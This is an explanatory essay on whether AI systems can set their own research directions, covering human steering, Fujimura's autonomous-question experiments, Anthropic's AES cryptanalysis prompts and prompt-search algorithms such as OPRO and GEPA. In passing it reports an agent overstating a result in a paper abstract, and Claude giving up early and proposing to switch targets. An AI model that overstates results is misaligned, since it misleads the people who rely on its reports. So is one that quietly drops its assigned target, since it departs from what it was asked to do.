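# Can AI systems find their own research directions? Searching over prompts and combining ideas without human steering

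## What it means for an AI to choose its own research direction

A research direction is a question and a general approach to answering it, chosen before the detailed work begins. Suppose a hospital wants fewer patients to fall on its wards. A nurse wonders whether falls cluster in the hour after the night shift takes over, and proposes to compare the ward's incident log with the staff rota. That question and plan are the direction. Copying out the log, lining up the dates and running the statistics may take weeks, but this work mostly carries out a choice the nurse has already made. A colleague with the same worry might have asked whether sleeping pills contribute to falls and checked the prescription records, which would have meant quite different work.

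AI systems have become very good at the weeks of work that follow the choice of a research problem. They run experiments, write papers and prove theorems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) records that a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In most such cases a person had picked the problem, and often did more than that. Whether software could take over the person's part depends a good deal on what that part includes.

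### Models, harnesses and verifiers

A language model is a program that continues text, starting from a prompt that sets its task and context. On its own the model can only write, so it needs other software to do research. When the model writes a request, such as one for a literature search, that software runs the search and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Engineers call this software a harness, and Liu repeats the usual definition of an agent as a model plus a harness.

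Liu's second definition describes a harness as a system for managing context, which should give the model what it needs at every step and nothing misleading. This definition is more useful here because it shows that a harness supplies prompts all the time. Ten hours into a run, the model's context probably consists mostly of search results, notes and the model's own earlier output, with the person's opening instruction a small part of it. It is therefore ordinary for a program to write prompts, but whether it can write the ones that set a direction is still an open question.

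A verifier is a procedure that automatically decides whether a result is correct, or better than the last one. The strictest verifiers are proof checkers such as Lean, a formal language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. For code, a test score can serve as the verifier. Liu's own proving agents use a less strict one, a second agent that referees each proof without having seen the reasoning behind it. Such referees sometimes miss errors. In one paper on number theory, a specialised checking agent found an error after three other AI systems had found none in twelve rounds. On the hospital ward, there is no verifier for the choice of direction, because no program can certify that the nurse asked the right question.

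### Where a person can steer

Steering is anything a person supplies that changes what the system works on. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, distinguishes three human decisions: setting the area, formulating and selecting the question, and choosing which outputs to report. A person can also steer by suggesting an approach, urging the system on, or deciding when it should stop.

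| Steering point | What the person does | On the hospital ward |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Says where to look | "Look into patient falls" |
| Question | Words a specific question, or picks one from a list of candidates | Do falls cluster after the shift change? |
| Approach | Suggests a method or a starting point | Match the incident log against the rota |
| Urging on | Says to continue or try harder, without adding content | "Keep at it" |
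| Stopping | Decides that the work is finished or hopeless | Gives up after a month without a pattern |
| Selection | Picks which results other people see | Reports the one ward in ten where the pattern appeared |

People's choices of research area and of which results to present are easy to overlook because neither has to appear in the transcript of a run. Fujimura points out that The AI Scientist, an early system that went from idea to finished paper, worked within a subfield of machine learning that its user specified. For its successor, the developers picked the most promising complete output to submit to a workshop. Such selection can make a system look much more reliable than it is. Suppose one attempt in twenty yields a worthwhile result. A team that makes fifty attempts and shows only the best has about a 92% chance of having a worthwhile result to show, and a reader who sees only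 that result can't distinguish the system from one that succeeds every time.

A person who chooses which questions to pursue sets the direction of the research, even if an AI wrote all of them. Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026), in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, describe deciding which questions are worth asking as one of the most distinctly human acts in research. They observe that AI generates many mathematical conjectures, most of them trivial, false or already known, and that human experts still decide which to pursue.

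Software has perhaps made its clearest progress in replacing human suggestions about how to approach a problem. Liu compares two attempts by the same model, GPT-6 Astra, at the Manin constant conjecture in number theory. Through the ordinary web interface, the model needed many rounds of human guidance. It reached a correct proof without any when run in a harness that alternates between writing a proof and refereeing it. This shows that such a loop can sometimes replace human guidance, but it does not establish how often, because it is a single case that a co-developer of the harness chose to present.

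Someone who tells an AI system to keep going has usually also judged that the problem deserves another day, and that judgment is a useful contribution. Software can supply the encouragement, since coding agents already have a command that keeps them working until they reach a goal.

The decision to stop matters for the same reason, and *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, includes it in its test for autonomy. The survey grades systems from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where AI completes research without needing people. It places The AI Scientist and its successor at L2, although both run from idea to manuscript, because people still set the agenda, decide whether a branch of work continues, and judge the results. To reach L3, a system would have to reject its own weak directions without routine human checking, and a longer pipeline would not be enough.

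Fujimura's experiment shows how far a person can withdraw from these points and how hard it is to withdraw completely. An ordinary coding agent received an instruction document that hinted at the research area in a sentence or two, as societal problems that can be studied with open data. Over five runs, the agent wrote 77 candidate questions and chose one per run, with no human selection. During the runs, a second agent sent it 14 fixed messages telling it to resume after interruptions and 5 messages passing on a review by another AI. None contained research advice from a person. Fujimura reported every run. The person appears to have kept only the choice of area and, through a 12-hour limit on the first draft, some say in when to stop.

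The instructions complicate the claim that the AI chose its own questions. The document and the separate procedure for formulating questions came to nearly ten thousand words, and Fujimura had revised them across 13 development runs in response to what earlier versions produced. The procedure required the agent to start from technologies that first became possible around 2024, avoid certain kinds of study, and use data available to anyone. Four of the five chosen studies ended up relying on the same kind of satellite data, which Fujimura attributes partly to the procedure and partly to the model. Fujimura also reintroduced selection after seeing the results of three later runs, by amending the registered plan so that the pilot run counted and the last planned run did not take place. Fujimura disclosed this as a deviation. Fujimura concludes that leaving the question to the AI makes the human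 choice of area "small, explicit and testable". That seems a fair description of the sentence that names the area, but less fair of the lengthy instructions around it.

A person can steer an AI through the harness, long before a run starts, as well as through messages during the run. Cunningham and Rush (2026) raise a similar worry about the many discoveries that began with generic prompts in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a note from the AI evaluation organisation METR. Even when a prompt contains no expertise, experts may have chosen the problem, shaped the model's training and checked the answer.

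### Solving a problem, choosing an approach, choosing the problem

Reports of AI discoveries tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that a system solved a problem someone had set. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had just solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks (quoted in Willison, 2026). This was an achievement, but Knuth had found the problem himself, and his willingness to spend weeks on it was already a strong hint that it was worth pursuing.

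A further claim is that the system chose how to approach the problem. Anthropic built a team of agents for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. The agents work in parallel, each proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing findings with the others. People still choose the research problem but no longer say how to attack it. Anthropic says the project is meant to free its researchers for vaguer, riskier bets that need human judgment. Liu describes a similar case in mathematics, in which an agent called Pharos worked on its own for 20 hours and found a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture in algebraic geometry, which mathematicians had proved decades earlier by other means. Without the agent software, the same model had failed even with an expert guiding it.

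The strongest claim is that the system chose the problem. Liu places this choice in the "discovery" stage of mathematical research, which consists of noticing phenomena and proposing conjectures to explain them. Liu's agents address two separate stages, problem solving and verification. Fujimura's runs are evidence that the system chose the problem, within the area that the instructions set.

A program can choose a research problem by picking at random from a list of open ones. People who doubt that machines can choose their own research direction doubt that they can choose well, which means identifying a question that is worth the work before anyone has done it. Researchers often call this skill taste. Showing that an agent picked its own question therefore reveals little about its taste until someone examines what it picked and what it passed over.

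Choosing an approach also overlaps with choosing a problem, because a large problem breaks into smaller ones, and anyone who decides how to attack it is choosing which of those to work on. Cunningham and Rush quote Anthropic's account of an earlier result connected with the Riemann hypothesis, in which a staff member who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. The person chose the main problem, but any smaller questions the model posed along the way were its own, and on a problem of that size they could amount to a research programme. Still, a well-known conjecture gives those questions a purpose, and an agent without such a target has to find one itself.

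### Patel's puzzle and the case for trying many prompts

The idea that models might lack only the right prompt to make discoveries grew out of a puzzle that is now mostly of historical interest. In the August 2023 podcast interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why models that had "basically the entire corpus of human knowledge memorized" had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a cure. Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries. He thought the models knew enough but were not yet skilled enough to combine what they knew, and he expected larger models to change that.

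The economist Tyler Cowen offered another possible answer in 2023: "I think they have, we just haven't asked them." He recalled the quip in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), but by then he was less sure of it, and Patel was reporting that nobody had given him a good answer. In *LLM Daydreaming*, the essayist Gwern developed a related idea, that models only work on what someone prompts them to do, while the valuable connections are ones nobody would know to ask for.

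According to Liu, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026 about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. It used a construction from algebraic number theory, which makes the result a clear example of joining facts from distant fields. By August, Cunningham and Rush counted three problems from long-standing lists of open mathematical questions that AI had helped solve that year. Discovery of software flaws had also sped up sharply. Reported vulnerabilities in cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, rose from 9 in all of 2025 to 36 by late June 2026, and AI was credited in 15 of the 36. But Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration across seven long-running measures of algorithmic efficiency.

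Cowen's quip and Amodei's answer suggest different remedies. If models lack skill, the remedy is a better model, which should then need only a plain prompt. If models lack the right questions, a program could try to supply them by writing many prompts, running the model on each, scoring the outputs, and using the scores to write better prompts. The hypothesis is that this search over prompts could replace the person who now supplies the direction.

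Recent history supports Amodei's answer more than Cowen's. For the vulnerability searches, the prompt that Cunningham and Rush quote was little more than a request to find a security flaw in a given program, and engineers without security training got working exploits overnight. If prompts that plain are enough, a lack of clever wording did not hold the earlier models back, at least on problems of this sort.

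But in these cases someone had already chosen the target, and a working exploit showed at once that the search had succeeded. We learn little from them about prompts for choosing a target. If searching over prompts helps, it is more likely to help with choosing an area and a question than with getting a better proof from a model that has already been given a statement to prove. That choice is also the hardest part to score, because the program needs some way to distinguish a promising question from a dull one before the work is done.

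## How the wording of a prompt sets the direction

Searching over prompts is only worthwhile if changing the prompt changes what the model works on. The most detailed record of this comes from Fujimura's 13 development runs, which preceded the five already described. Fujimura noted the reason for each change to the instructions and kept all the questions the agent considered, including the one it chose.

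### Changing a sentence, changing the subject

In the first run Fujimura named no field and gave no procedure for choosing a question. The agent came up with two candidates, both in mathematics. It picked an exact calculation for a variant of the birthday problem and finished in about 12 minutes of the three hours it had. Fujimura then set the field to computer science for nine runs, and after that dropped the field and pointed the agent towards societal problems. These are the runs where the shifts are easiest to see:

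| Run | Model | Instructions about the area | Candidate questions | Chosen study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | GPT-6 Sol | None | 2 of 2 on mathematics | A birthday problem |
| 004 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science, with "AI-era problems" welcome | 9 of 16 on AI or tools for it | Silent errors in coding agents' editing tools |
| 006 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science, for readers who are future AI research agents | 16 of 19 on AI behaviour or research practice | Whether agents check less when results support their hypothesis |
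| 009 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Computer science, for researchers and practitioners in the field | 11 of 15 on computer systems | Document retrieval |
| 010 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Same as 009 | 9 of 15 on computer systems | Savings from caching in workflows |
| 011 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Societal problems, using open data | 14 of 15 on societal problems | Monitoring PFAS chemicals in drinking water |
| 013 | Claude Opus 5.5 | New technologies applied to societal problems | 15 of 15 on societal problems | Machine translation of Japan's new weather warnings |

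An agent asked for societal problems predictably proposes societal problems. More surprisingly, wording that was not an instruction about the topic also influenced the direction in some cases.

One of these was the description of the readers. When the instructions described them as future AI research agents, Claude mostly proposed studies of AI behaviour and of research practice. Three runs later, the instructions described them as human researchers and practitioners, and no candidate was about either subject. A change of model probably accounts for more of this drop than the new description does. Fujimura switched models first, in run 008, while the old description was still in place, and candidates on those subjects had already fallen from 15 of 18 to 4 of 15.

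In run 010, the unintended influence came from the run's practical rules. Seven of the 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or the removal of duplicate data, and the agent was working under limits of that kind. Fujimura thinks it drew its topics from its own working conditions. The next version included an instruction not to do this. A program that searches over prompts would have the same problem, because every line in the model's context is part of the prompt, including lines written for other purposes.

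Runs 009 and 010 used the same wording about the area and produced many of the same ideas. Seven of the candidates in run 010 matched candidates from run 009, although neither run had access to the other.

That repetition makes the jump in run 011 more convincing. The model and its environment were the same as in the previous two runs, which had produced no societal candidates, and none of the new candidates matched an old one. But Fujimura had changed several things at once, removing the field and adding named readers, a warning about resource limits, and a sentence about societal problems. Fujimura never tried removing the field without adding that sentence, and says that the development runs are observations, not controlled comparisons.

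The development work was itself a slow search over prompts. After each run, a second agent wrote an assessment, the assessments led to the next version of the instructions, and Fujimura approved each version. The search had no score, so Fujimura could see that the topics had changed but could not measure whether PFAS monitoring was a better subject than workflow caches.

### A procedure for forming the question

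Within the area, Fujimura relied on a written procedure of about 2,400 words, which takes the agent through six steps:

1. The agent writes down the first three questions that come to mind. It may still choose one of them, but may give it no more than 2 out of 5 for being non-obvious.
2. It lists at least six recent technologies and describes what each makes possible without using its name. Then it looks outside computer science for people who could not make some judgment before and now could. From these it writes at least twelve questions, with no technology or field supplying more than a third.
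3. It checks each question for six faults. The study might not need the new technology, for instance, or the answer might follow from the definitions, or no possible answer would change anyone's decision.
4. It searches for earlier work on the best five, runs small feasibility tests on the best three, and scores every candidate on seven qualities.
5. It sends the best five to a different model for a single critique, without revealing its scores or its favourite.
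6. It picks the question with the highest total for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability, and writes down the objections it expects.

Much of this is meant to fix earlier problems. The agent repeated itself when it wrote candidates from memory, so the second step makes it start from technologies. Reviewers of the development papers most often complained that the main result followed from definitions or from how the data were made, so there is a check for that. Nothing enforces the checks, though, and the scores are the agent's opinion of its own questions.

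In the five runs that followed, the agent took between 33 and 72 minutes to settle on a topic. Fujimura sorted the 77 candidates into nine fields, from the environment (17) and disasters and water (14) down to cultural heritage (3). Despite this spread, the starting points were much the same each time. All five runs listed the same satellite data and AI weather model among their technologies, and the first "obvious" question in every run was about heat.

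The critique cost about $2 a run. It never changed which question the agent chose, but it did improve how the agent studied that question. In a project on Swiss crops, the critic pointed out that calibrating and testing against the same map would hide the map's errors, and the agent switched to farmers' own declarations. A separate reviewing agent then re-ran the analysis behind each first draft and reproduced its numbers. It objected mainly to how the results were interpreted. The worst case was a paper on wetlands whose abstract reported an improvement from satellite data, although scrambled data had produced changes just as large. After the review, the agent wrote that it had not established the improvement.

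Fujimura had two other AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, review each final paper twice. Gemini rated all five good enough for a workshop, assuming an acceptance rate of about 70%, and gave them a mean score of 5.4 out of 10. Muse gave them a mean of 4.1, rated them borderline for a workshop in seven of its ten reviews, and rejected two papers outright in one review each. The two models scored the research questions 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the model rated the main answer as partly predictable from the study's design, which is a serious weakness in a research question.

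No human expert has graded the papers, and nobody has calibrated these AI scores against human decisions. Fujimura also made no controlled comparison of runs with and without the procedure, so it may have helped a lot or hardly at all. The area sentence seems to have had a large effect on the subject, but there is no comparable evidence that any wording improved the questions. Fujimura says the system is weakest at choosing a question that matters.

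### What one researcher typed during the AES work

Fujimura's agent received only fixed messages after it started. A person following a run can respond to what the model is doing, and Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) includes a rare record of what such a person wrote.

The post describes two projects with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other improved the best known attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the standard cipher for much of the world's data. Neither result affects systems in use. The published prompts, which still contain their typing errors, all come from the AES project. Willison (2026) lists them next to the 60 hours that the HAWK work took, so they are easy to mistake for HAWK prompts.

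Anthropic published no prompts for the HAWK work. It describes the human's role as project management, such as advising on how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking. The person involved knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography.

AES works by repeating the same scrambling operation for ten rounds, and researchers test its safety margin by attacking versions with fewer. An Anthropic researcher built a harness in which Claude could propose hypotheses and test them, and asked for an attack better than the best existing one. The first runs ended with Claude giving up. In one message it wrote that "there's nothing easy to find; this is the most-studied block cipher in existence". The researcher then sent five messages over the course of the project:

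| What Claude had been doing | From the researcher's message | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting that the problem was too hard | "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try" | Countering pessimism |
| Finding new ideas for six rounds | "why not do aes-128 r7?" (seven rounds) | Raising the target |
| Looking for simple attacks, a few hours later | "we want to find new attacks" | Setting the standard of ambition |
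| Proposing a different cipher, the next morning | "no we don't want to change the targets" | Insisting on the target |
| Still working, that night | "we want proper research to find genuinly hard findings" | Setting the standard of ambition |

The functions overlap a little. The message rejecting a change of cipher also asked for something worth publishing, and the one about seven rounds reminded Claude that the goal was to beat existing approaches.

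The five messages, as printed, total fewer than a hundred words, while Claude had produced about a billion tokens (word fragments) by the end. The messages contain no cryptographic ideas, but they did steer the work. If nobody had objected, Claude might well have spent the following days on a different cipher. Anthropic describes the discovery as fully autonomous in one place and almost entirely autonomous in another, and the second description is fairer.

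It is harder to tell how much each message mattered. Only the first allows even a rough before-and-after comparison. Claude had been giving up before it, and afterwards rewrote the harness to demand genuinely new ideas and made progress on six rounds. Claude found the central idea three days after the last message, and nobody repeated the project without the encouragement to see whether it would have done so anyway. The prompts are also public because the project succeeded. Anthropic reports much smaller gains on several other ciphers and hash functions, but not what its researchers typed while working on those.

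### Why a model might not try

Claude's pessimism about AES had some basis. Experts have studied the cipher for a quarter of a century, and probably nothing easy remained to be found. But Claude was wrong to conclude that looking for something hard was pointless.

A model's training data ends at a certain date, so it still describes problems solved after that date as open. In July 2026, John D. Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebraic geometry, before a counterexample appeared. The counterexample had been announced a couple of days earlier, but Claude replied that the question rested on a mistake because nobody had found one (Cook, 2026, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*). minimaxir (2026) quotes a user who gave the counterexample itself to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and watched it verify the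 result in seven different ways.

These two anecdotes are about out-of-date knowledge, which is a different fault from unwillingness to try. They also suggest that out-of-date knowledge does little harm once the model has something concrete to check. It could do more harm when a model chooses a direction, because the model has nothing to check yet and must guess which problems it can solve. It presumably bases that guess on what people and older, weaker models had achieved by the time its training data ended. A prompt can correct this fairly easily, for instance by giving the date and some recent results.

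A second agent can sometimes correct it too. In the HAWK project, one of Claude's worker agents dismissed an idea as infeasible, though it later became the key to the result. Another worker that had been looking at the same idea found a way to make it work, and the two agreed after exchanging messages. Anthropic does not credit a person with saving the idea in this case.

### The Jacobian prompt is missing

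It would help to know what Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, typed to get the Jacobian counterexample from Claude Fable 5. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. It says that if a map's Jacobian determinant, a measure of local stretching, has the same non-zero value everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo it. In Alpöge's example, as Fortune (2026) explains, the determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points to the same place, so no map can undo it. Algebra software can confirm this in moments.

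Alpöge's prompt is not public. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026), who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, writes that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found his counterexample, beyond his use of the model. Van den Essen set out to find one by elementary means instead. People did choose the problem. According to Fortune, Alpöge credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with suggesting it to him.

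The Jacobian case therefore doesn't show whether a plain request was enough or whether the prompt contained a mathematical hint. An outside forum user, SonOfLilit, tried to work backwards from the answer in *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*. SonOfLilit gave the counterexample to one copy of Claude Fable and asked it to write a guide to finding it without giving the answer away. A second copy then tried to follow the guide. SonOfLilit removed details when the task was too easy and added hints when it was too hard.

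This produced a guide that worked, but it is weak evidence about the original prompt. The first copy knew the answer, so it could give hints towards the right approach that nobody could have written beforehand. The final version also contains more help than the model needed, because SonOfLilit stopped simplifying it at bedtime. Still, cutting a prompt down until the model fails is a good, direct way to measure how much of the direction came from the prompt, and a program could do it wherever it can check the answer.

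### What someone could write in advance

Whether a search over prompts can replace the person depends largely on how many of that person's messages required reading the AI's output. On the AES project, fewer did than one might expect.

An instruction that sets the standard of ambition, such as "Find something new and worth publishing, and ignore easy improvements", could go into the opening prompt of almost any project, and a harness could repeat it every few hours. Scientific American reports that the prompts were similarly general in the work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, where people did little more than tell Claude to "keep going" and the like.

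Keeping the AI on its original target is nearly as easy to automate. A fixed instruction not to switch would do, or a second agent could occasionally compare the current work with the original request. But switching is sometimes right. When the researcher refused to let Claude move to another cipher, they were also judging that AES deserved more days and money. Someone writing a fixed instruction on the first day would have to make that judgment before having anything to base it on.

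Countering Claude's pessimism did require someone to read the failed runs, but perhaps only once. The pessimism might have been justified, so the reader had to recognize that Claude was giving up too early. Now that this is known, the same message applies to many hard problems and can go into the prompt from the start. Claude itself turned the researcher's remark into new instructions for the harness. Algorithms that rewrite prompts after reading failed attempts might be able to make the diagnosis too.

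A prompt that always forbids giving up is wrong when the problem is out of reach. That mistake is expensive, as the HAWK and AES projects each cost roughly $100,000 in computing. Telling a model that it must find something publishable may also lead the model to overrate its results. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct, so a harness that ran a hundred projects with such a prompt would need a much faster way to check results.

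The short message about seven rounds is the hardest one to write in advance, because the researcher had to know that Claude had made progress on six rounds and decide that this was not yet worth stopping for. A general rule, such as moving to a harder version after each success, could imitate the message for a cipher, where the versions are already numbered and published work shows which of them matter. Most research questions have no such numbered versions, so somebody has to decide what the harder and more valuable version would be.

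## Searching over prompts: the algorithm and what it needs

Unlike Fujimura's revisions by hand, an automatic search over prompts can't work without a score. Let M be the model together with its harness, M(p) the output when it starts from prompt p, and V a procedure that gives each output a number. The task is to find the prompt p that maximises

E[V(M(p))]

where E is the average over many runs, since the same prompt leads to different output each time. Runs cost money, so there is also a limit on how many the search may use.

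In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) state the problem in nearly this form, but they average over a collection of similar tasks, such as exam questions, because they want a prompt that also works on new tasks of the same kind. A research project often has only one task, and a prompt's average score on it may not matter much. Suppose prompt A always produces a small improvement worth 1 point, while each run of prompt B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a discovery worth 500 points and otherwise produces nothing. A has the better average, 1 point against 0.5. But someone who wants a discovery and can do 3,000 runs should use B, which has about a 95% chance of producing at least one.

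### The loop

Most prompt searches repeat the same five steps:

1. **Propose.** A language model writes one or more new prompts, usually after seeing some earlier ones.
2. **Run.** The harness starts the working model from each new prompt.
3. **Score.** V grades the outputs. To save money, many systems try a new prompt on a few tasks first and continue to the full set only if it does well.
4. **Keep.** The program stores the promising prompts with their scores and drops the rest.
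5. **Mutate.** The program picks a stored prompt and asks a model to change it, or to merge it with another. The result is the next proposal, and the loop continues until the budget runs out.

Once V exists, no step requires a person. The main algorithms differ in what they include in the model's input when it writes the next prompt, and in which old prompts they keep.

### How the main algorithms choose the next prompt

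Two Google DeepMind systems from 2023 established the basic method for searching over prompts. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented OPRO, which shows a model the 20 best prompts so far, their scores and three sample questions, then asks for a different prompt that will score higher. It collects eight new prompts per step, for up to 200 steps. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the best prompt it found was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step."

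In the same experiments, prompts with nearly the same meaning got very different scores. "Let's think step by step" gave 71.8% accuracy and "Let's solve the problem together" gave 60.5%, but a sentence combining the two gave only 49.4%. This irregularity makes it hard for a search to improve prompts gradually. OPRO also needs a capable model. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) tested it with Llama 2 70B, and the prompt OPRO found scored 28.0%, well below the 48.7% from showing the model two worked examples.

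*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) evolves a population of 50 units. Each unit holds task prompts and a mutation prompt, an instruction for rewriting them (for example, "Make a variant of the prompt"). The program pairs units at random, scores each on 100 questions, and overwrites the loser with an altered copy of the winner. It sometimes rewrites the mutation prompt too, so the search method evolves along with the prompts. The best prompt for GSM8K, a set of math word problems, was essentially the single word "SOLUTION". Few people would have thought of it, and it contains no idea about arithmetic.

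OPRO reduces each run to one number, while GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) also uses the written record of the run. It runs a stored prompt on a few tasks and collects the model's reasoning, its tool calls, and any text the scoring program produced, such as an error message. In a separate call, a language model uses this record to diagnose what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt scores better on those few tasks, GEPA tests it on a separate selection set and stores it.

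GEPA then picks the next prompt to improve. For each task in the selection set, it finds the stored prompts that score highest. It drops any prompt if another is at least as good on every task and better on some. It then picks one of the rest at random, favouring prompts that score highest on many tasks. A prompt with a poor average can therefore survive if it is the only one that solves some difficult task. Over four benchmarks, Agrawal and colleagues measured an average gain of 12.4 points with this selection rule, against 6.1 when the search always improved the top-scoring prompt and 5.1 when it kept the top four.

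| Method | Measured by | Test | Score before and after | Size of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPRO | Yang and colleagues | GSM8K, with PaLM 2-L | 71.8 → 80.2 | Up to 1,600 prompts, each on about 260 questions |
| Promptbreeder | Fernando and colleagues | GSM8K, with PaLM 2-L | 71.8 → 83.9 | 50 units over 20–30 generations, 100 questions per scoring |
| GEPA | Agrawal and colleagues | Average of six benchmarks, with Qwen3 8B | 45.2 → 54.9 | About 3,900 runs per benchmark |

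The starting score in the first two rows is for "Let's think step by step", the best hand-written prompt in OPRO's comparison for this model. OPRO's full search could take around 400,000 question attempts, roughly a hundred times as many as GEPA used, although the tasks were different. Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. Reinforcement learning averaged 48.9 with 24,000 runs per benchmark, though it did beat GEPA by 38 to 32 on the AIME, a mathematics competition.

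AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, applies the loop to computer programs (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). Each prompt contains several earlier programs with their scores, and the model proposes edits to one of them. In an extra step, the model can also suggest instructions and background for the prompts, which the system stores in a separate database and evolves in the same way as the programs.

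Novikov and colleagues switched off prompt evolution for one task, the search for faster ways to multiply matrices, and got worse results for the same computing budget. They suggest that evolving the prompt might outdo a human prompter, but this comparison didn't include a person who read the output and adjusted the instructions. Results were also worse when they removed evolution entirely and gave the model the same starting program every time. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source counterpart, a plain form of evolution needed more than twice as many evaluations as the full method to pack 26 circles into a square equally well.

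Newer systems mostly refine the parts of this loop. Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA uses most of its runs to test prompts for selection and only a minority to learn from them. *APEX* (2026) selects its test data as the search proceeds. *EvoX* (2026) evolves the search strategy together with the solutions, much as Promptbreeder did with its mutation prompts. It remains unclear when merging two prompts helps. GEPA's merge step raised the average gain for GPT-4.1 Mini from 12.2 to 13.3 points but lowered it for Qwen3 8B from 9.6 to 7.2, and *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) investigates why.

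### What the winning prompts contain

In all these tests, someone already knew the right answers or had an exact way to measure success. The winning prompts often contain advice on how to do a known type of task. One of GEPA's prompts, for a system that answers questions by searching twice, began as a single line asking for a search query and grew to more than a page. The final version tells the model to look for what the first search missed. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the whole region, the second query should name the region. This is a sensible research habit, but it doesn't help the model choose a research question.

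Other gains seem to come from how the model formats its answers. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) used GEPA with a DeepSeek model on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 maths problems. Two rewrites of the prompt raised the score by 5.6 points. A handwritten prompt raised it by 2.0 points, which could have been chance. The rewrites told the model to put only the final answer in a box, prefer exact values to decimals, and write multiple-choice answers in a set way. They also included some reminders about particular areas of mathematics. The result comes from one search, so another might do better or worse. Gains may be smaller when people have already tuned the prompt. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) reports improvements of 1.5 and 2.8 points over hand-tuned instructions for an AI reviewer, using a prompt four and a half times as long.

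A search can also overfit to the tasks used to score its prompts. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt for a coding agent grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195. The added lines were lessons organised by individual task. Some appeared to contain details specific to the training tasks, and the lessons transferred badly to new tasks.

The finding most relevant to research directions comes from tic-tac-toe. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) counted the different ways that 200 games against a fixed opponent unfolded. The count was 96 with the original prompt and only 6 with GEPA's best prompt, which improved play modestly. Repeating the same good moves does little harm in tic-tac-toe, but a prompt that leads to the same few research ideas on every run loses most of its value after the first few runs. GEPA keeps its stored prompts varied, but this does not guarantee that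 any one of them produces varied output.

### Searches aimed at research problems

GEPA most resembles research when it searches on the same tasks it has to solve. Agrawal and colleagues tested this on writing fast low-level programs for an AMD chip. They used the same set of tasks for learning and for selection, since the prompt didn't need to work on anything else. With GPT-4o and up to ten rounds of corrections, the programs used 4.25% of the relevant part of the chip's capacity on average. With GEPA, this rose to 30.52%. Agrawal and colleagues call these results early, but the results suggest that overfitting, normally a fault in a prompt search, is harmless when there is a single problem to solve. GEPA still had an exact score from the chip within moments.

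Systems that try to automate whole research projects tend to search over ideas but keep their prompts fixed. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) includes the general prompt that the developers wrote for The AI Scientist. In it, they ask an "experienced AI researcher" for high-impact ideas that resemble exciting grant proposals. A search over prompts would start from that prompt and look for a better one.

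*ScientistTwo* (2026) comes closer to a search. In each round, an agent reads the results of all earlier experiments, including the failures, and proposes refined ideas. The system also adds some of its untested original ideas, starting with the most novel, so that it does not keep returning to its early favourites. *EvoScientist* (2026) keeps a memory of lessons about research directions, which its agent consults when it forms new ideas. The memory therefore acts as a kind of prompt that changes with experience. A conference track for AI-written papers accepted six of EvoScientist's papers and gave one a best paper award. However, neither system compares many opening prompts by the value of the research each one leads to, which is the experiment needed to test the hypothesis about prompts. The published searches have mostly been run on benchmarks instead.

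One result already gives some reason to doubt that a good average is the right target. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a system that automatically tested hundreds of model-written ideas for training language models and let the model learn from the results. The average score of the model's ideas improved but the best score did not, which is a real instance of the problem with prompts A and B.

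### How many runs a rare success takes

A short calculation gives a sense of the cost. The numbers in it are illustrative and not measurements.

Let h be the hit rate, the chance that one run produces a result worth having. If runs are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − h)^n. To bring this down to d, a program needs

n = ln(d) / ln(1 − h)

runs. Suppose one run in 10,000 succeeds and a 5% risk of total failure is acceptable, so h = 0.0001 and d = 0.05. Then n comes to 29,956, or about 30,000 runs. At $10 each, they cost $300,000. At the $100,000 or so that the AES project consumed, they would cost $3 billion. For a 95% chance of success, a quick rule is to divide 3 by the hit rate, so a prompt that made success ten times as likely would cut the bill to a tenth.

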